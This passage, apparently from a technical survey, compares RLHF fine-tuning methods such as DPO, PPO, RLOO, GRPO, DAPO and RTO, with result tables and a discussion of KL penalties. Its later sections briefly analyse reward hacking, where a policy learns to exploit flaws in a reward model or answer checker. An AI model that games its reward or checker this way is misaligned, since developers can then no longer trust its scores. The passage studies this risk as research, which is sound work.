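Promoting rare responses weakens the protection against reward model errors, which are most likely for responses that the data hardly cover. If a reward model mistakenly gives BB a reward of 1 in the four-response example, the Gibbs policy produces it 3% of the time. Under MARA, BB counts as a good response and its probability rises to 32%. MARA is therefore safer when a program can check the answers than when the reward comes from a learned model.

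## Which fine-tuning method does the connection favour in which situation?

The connection is most useful when the responses already exist, because the log-ratio equation holds for any response, regardless of what produced it. When new samples take little compute to generate and the only reward comes at the end of the response, a plain policy gradient that treats each response as one action does at least as well as PPO and needs less memory. Working token by token helps when there is information beyond the final reward about which tokens were good. Many recipes for training on checkable answers now set $\beta$ to zero, in which case most of the theory no longer applies.

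### A fixed dataset

A developer who has only preference pairs can run DPO. The prompt's soft value cancels within each pair, so DPO needs no reward model, value network or sampling. Training a reward model and then running PPO requires much more. Wang and colleagues list several models, two rounds of data collection and monitoring for overfitting.

If there is compute to spare for sampling, the evidence favours using it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with methods that sample fresh responses and score them with a reward model, using GPT-4 as the judge. RLOO with four samples per prompt beat DPO by 11.3 points when Pythia-6.9B was trained on Reddit summaries (TL;DR). On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), it won by 4.7 points with Pythia-6.9B and 2.2 points with Llama-7B. Swamy and colleagues found a similar gain on summaries in a more controlled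 experiment. The case for sampling is fairly strong on these tasks, but it depends on the algorithm, since PPO lost to DPO in both dialogue tests.

Some datasets contain single responses with scores, such as user ratings or programs that passed or failed their tests. DPO can't use these responses without pairing them up. ShiQ, DRO, OREO and SPO can use them directly, because they don't need a second response to find the prompt's soft value. The evidence here is weaker, because most of it comes from the papers that introduced the methods. The experiments for ShiQ, OREO and SPO also used different models, data and baselines, so their results can't be used to rank the three. ShiQ is the easiest to try because it adds no network.

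A fixed dataset also saves memory, because a program can run the reference model over the data once, store the log-probabilities it needs and unload the model before training starts. But no method can make up for missing coverage, because the data don't determine the probability of responses unlike any they contain.

### Fresh samples and one final reward

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO solves problems that RLHF mostly doesn't have. PPO's designers wanted to train networks from random weights, where noisy gradients can ruin a policy. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so the noise does less damage.

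They tested this by varying or removing parts of PPO. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far the advantage estimate relies on the value network instead of the actual return. Training reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1, where the estimate uses the full return, towards 0. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off slightly improved the reward. Since text transitions are deterministic and the reward model scores only finished responses, they then treated the whole response as one action. The table gives win rates against the datasets' own responses.

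| Method | Action | TL;DR | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples per prompt | Response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | – | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

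The rows for REINFORCE and the policy gradient with a learned baseline give the fairest comparison between treating the whole response as one action and treating each token as one, because neither method clips its updates or replaces part of the return with a value estimate. Their scores differ by only 0.3 to 3 points. Treating the response as one action therefore did not worsen the results here, and it removed the need for a separate network to learn the baseline.

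RLOO's much larger lead over PPO is harder to interpret. On Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. The short PPO responses look more like the result of a badly tuned run than of a weakness in the token view. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't study overoptimisation of the reward model or check GPT-4's judgements against human ones.

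The four-response example shows the trade-off between the two kinds of estimate. At the start of training, the average reward is 0.58 and responses that begin with A succeed half the time, so the advantage of A is −0.08. A whole-response method with a baseline of 0.58 gives A a weight of 0.42 when the response succeeds and −0.58 when it fails. These weights average −0.08, but their standard deviation is 0.5, so it takes about 156 responses that begin with A to reduce the standard error to 0.04. At $\lambda=0$, an exact value network would give −0.08 every time. But if the network overestimates A's chance of success at 0.65, the weight is +0.07 every time, and more samples won't correct it. Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest that noise is a smaller problem than bias for short answers.

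Whole-response weights can also work for long reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a variant of GRPO that gives every token of a response the same advantage. With answers of up to 20,480 tokens, it brought the Qwen2.5-32B base model to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. One of its changes, called "token-level loss", affects how the loss is averaged, not how credit is assigned. GRPO averages the loss within each response first, so a token in a long response counts for less. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the batch instead, which raised the score from 41% to 42% and made training more stable.

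### When token-level rewards pay

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, argue for token-level rewards and propose Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). In their theoretical argument, a learner searches for the response to which a strong language model assigns the highest probability. The learner submits responses and receives log-probabilities as rewards. The vocabulary has $A$ tokens, responses have $H$ tokens, and the most likely response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$.

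If the reward is the log-probability of the whole response, the learner may have to try all $A^H$ responses. A token-by-token reward shows where a response went wrong. Once the probability of the text so far drops below $A^{-\xi}$, every response with that beginning is worse than the best one, so the learner can rule them all out together. Zhong and colleagues conclude that $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ responses are then enough.

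That count is too low, because the learner can go wrong at any position. Suppose there are two tokens to choose from, responses are 10 tokens long, and the right token always has probability 0.95. The best response then has probability of about 0.6, so $\xi=1$ and the formula gives four tries. An unlucky learner could get the first token wrong on the first try, the second on the second try and so on, and would need 10. A bound of $H\,A^{\xi+1}$ is safe. The gap is still huge whenever $\xi$ is much smaller than $H$.

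A more serious limitation is that the argument assumes access to token rewards. When the reference model is counted as part of the reward, $\beta\log\pi^*$ is the soft advantage, so these rewards already contain the result of planning ahead. The proposition shows the value of that extra information, but not that treating tokens as actions helps when the only reward is a final score.

RTO gets the extra information from preference pairs. It first runs DPO to obtain a policy $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$, then trains with PPO on the token reward

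$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|s_t)}$$

and adds a reward model's score at the end of the response. Zhong and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers, and the scores below include corrections for length and style.

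| Method | Where the learned reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | End of the response | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO's reward, all moved to the end | End of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO's reward, moved to sentence ends | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | Every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| PPO with DPO's rewards as shaping | Every token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

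The three versions of RTO's reward have the same total and therefore the same optimum, but scores on both benchmarks rise as the reward arrives earlier. In the last row, Zhong and colleagues gave each token its DPO reward and subtracted the sum of these rewards at the end, which leaves only the reward model's score as the total. This is potential-based shaping, with the running sum of DPO log-ratios as the potential, so it can't change the optimal policy. The result is still about as good as RTO's, so the benefit comes from faster or more reliable learning. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

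Shaping doesn't change exact advantages, so PPO with a perfect value network would gain nothing from it. Neither would a whole-response method, because it uses only the total reward. RTO's gain is evidence that PPO's value network was poor at identifying which tokens mattered and that DPO's log-ratios were better at it.

This reconciles RTO with Ahmadian and colleagues' results. Their token-level methods had to work out each token's credit from the same final scores that the whole-response methods used, whereas RTO gets it from a model trained on preferences. Both papers report that their methods beat PPO, but Zhong and colleagues' benchmark table doesn't include RLOO, so it is unclear whether RTO or RLOO would perform better. RTO's weakness is its reliance on the DPO model, whose log-ratios are advantages only to the extent that DPO has found the optimal policy.

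For long reasoning, the evidence on token-level credit is mixed. OREO lost accuracy on mathematics when its loss treated the solution as a single unit, and SPO improved on programming when fresh completions corrected its intermediate values. But DAPO did well without token-level credit. When a task gives rewards at separate turns, a method that can use their timing has a natural advantage. ShiQ's lead on multi-turn function calling supports this, though the test had only 40 examples.

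A better model can also provide token-level information. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in different domains with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then training one student on its own samples to minimise a weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_E)$ over the experts $\pi_E$. This objective is RLHF's KL penalty without the reward, with the experts replacing the reference model. Earlier work used each sampled token's log-ratio as its advantage. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this was too noisy and compares the full next-token distributions instead.

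The choice of algorithm may matter less than these comparisons suggest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a standard sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation with no new algorithm, and credits essentially all of its gains to better training tasks and environments.

### Old samples, tools and users

The log-ratio equation needs no importance weights for text that an older copy of the policy wrote, which is Zhang's argument for KLPO. But KLPO has not yet been tested in experiments, and the tests of AGRO and SPO are small compared with industrial training runs. Developers of large open models have instead kept the policy gradient and added corrections to it. *Olmo 3* (2025) multiplies the loss by a capped ratio of the probabilities that the training and generation software assign. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) leaves some off-policy responses out of the loss and reports more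 stable training in certain settings. These corrections are the safer choice for a developer who needs a method proven at scale.

Regression methods can also lose useful information when prompts are filtered by outcome. DAPO discards prompts for which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. This is harmless for a policy gradient without a KL penalty, because every advantage in such a group is zero. In log-ratio regression, however, equal rewards mean that the log-ratios should also be equal, so the loss corrects any differences between them. Zhang's analysis therefore assumes no filtering of responses by outcome.

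When tools or users respond unpredictably, the model may be unable to reach the Gibbs distribution over transcripts. The policy gradient is still correct, because the environment's probabilities don't depend on the network's weights. The training code only has to exclude the tool's tokens from the loss. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse data, does this with a mask that selects only the tokens the model wrote.

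DPO's token rewards, and therefore RTO, are a worse fit, because when a tool's output is random they partly credit the model's tokens for good luck. The mathematical case for policy gradients here is solid, but it doesn't account for noise, and learning from long conversations with one reward at the end may take many runs. A value network or several runs from the same point can average out some of the luck.

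The methods' costs compare as follows.

| Method | Data | Networks during training | Uses intermediate rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Policy, reference model | No |
| ShiQ | Scored responses from any source | Policy, reference model | Yes |
| DRO | Scored responses from any source | Policy, reference model, value network | No |
| RLOO, GRPO | Several fresh responses per prompt | Policy, reference model, reward model | Usually only their total |
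| PPO | Fresh responses | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | Yes |
| RTO | Preference pairs, then fresh responses | Policy, reference model, DPO model, small reward model, small value network | Yes |
| KLPO, single tokens | One response per prompt, with the sampler's probabilities | Policy, reward model | No, in its published form |
| GRPO with $\beta=0$ and an automatic checker | Several fresh responses per prompt | Policy | Usually only their total |

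### Training without a KL penalty

Omitting the KL penalty, as in the last row of the table, has become common for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* gives the usual reason, which is that RLHF tries to improve a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to reason at length has to move far, so the restriction is unnecessary. The paper does not test this argument, since the breakdown of its improvement has no entry for removing the penalty. *Olmo 3* calls the omission common practice and reports that it caused neither overoptimisation nor instability.

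Some recipes from 2026 also drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics, drops it because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit into the memory of two H100 GPUs. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the KL-regularised objective and then sets $\beta=0$, citing recent work.

The practice isn't universal. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the penalty by domain and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can help in mathematics. Where it keeps the penalty, it multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's. Differentiating this ratio supplies the part of the gradient that K3 otherwise misses when used in the loss. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, keeps a penalty in both its PPO and GRPO runs.

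When $\beta$ is zero, the optimum is no longer unique, because any policy that produces only top-scoring responses is optimal. The Gibbs formula is undefined because it divides by $\beta$. The log-ratio losses stop working because the policy enters them only through $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO loss becomes $\log 2$ for every policy, and the squared losses compare the reward with a value estimate that doesn't depend on the policy. Policy gradients still work, which helps explain why recipes without a KL penalty use them.

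Without a unique optimum, the result depends on the path training takes. In the four-response example, suppose each response has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, starting from the reference model. Each logit changes at the rate $\pi(y)(R(y)-J)$, where $J$ is the current average reward. AB and BA have the same reward, but AB's logit rises faster because AB is more probable. By the time 99% of responses are correct, AB has about 92.5% of the probability and BA 6.5%. The ratio between them has grown from 2.2 to 14 and keeps growing. With a KL penalty, the optimum approaches 69% AB and 31% BA as $\beta$ approaches zero.

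### What still limits drift

PPO-style clipping limits how far a token's probability can usefully move while training reuses one batch. DAPO clips the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28, raising the usual upper limit of 1.2 to give unlikely tokens more room to grow. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% in one round, but each round's limit is relative to the updated policy, so the same token could pass 50% after 16 rounds. If training takes only one gradient step per batch, as in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the ratio is always 1 and clipping never takes effect. The policy's movement is then limited mainly by the number of steps and the learning rate. That paper's runs have no KL penalty and usually stop after 200 steps.

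Training also slows by itself on prompts the model has mastered, because groups with equal rewards give no gradient. This doesn't stop a policy from learning to exploit a flaw in the checker, as long as some of its samples still don't exploit it.

A developer can instead penalise divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$, which needs no separate reference model. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) applies the identity behind the Gibbs policy with $\pi_k$ as the reference, so each round again has a unique closed-form optimum. As with REBEL and KLPO, this penalty limits drift only within a round.

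*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that even this weak anchor can matter. In small experiments that trained models from scratch with only a final reward, GRPO without a KL term collapsed, and its error rose during training. A penalty towards the policy that had generated the batch prevented this, probably because training made several passes over the same samples. These were not pretrained language models, so the result doesn't contradict *Olmo 3*.

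*Where to Look* (2026) reports a case with a pretrained model that explores a scene to reach a given viewpoint. Single-turn GRPO lowered its success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% at $\beta=0.05$ and to 9.4% at $\beta=0.01$. The penalty limited the damage from a training signal that didn't suit the task, but skipping this stage would have been better.

The protection a KL penalty offers depends on what the reference model already does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an idealised analysis of training with imperfect checkers, shows that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The policy is guaranteed to exploit the checker rarely only if the reference model does so rarely and the KL divergence is small. If the reference model exploits a flaw in 0.1% of its responses, a policy with a divergence of 2 nats can exploit it in about 39%.

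There is more reason to keep a KL penalty when the reward model is learned, because the penalty is meant to guard against the reward model's errors. The best penalty can vary in strength or use a changing reference model. In the RLHF experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lowering $\beta$ in stages worked notably better than keeping it constant, but periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy worked better still. The two schedules have the same optimum at every stage. The paper attributes the difference to the penalty keeping the policy, after a reset, near a region where the reward model has so far been reliable.
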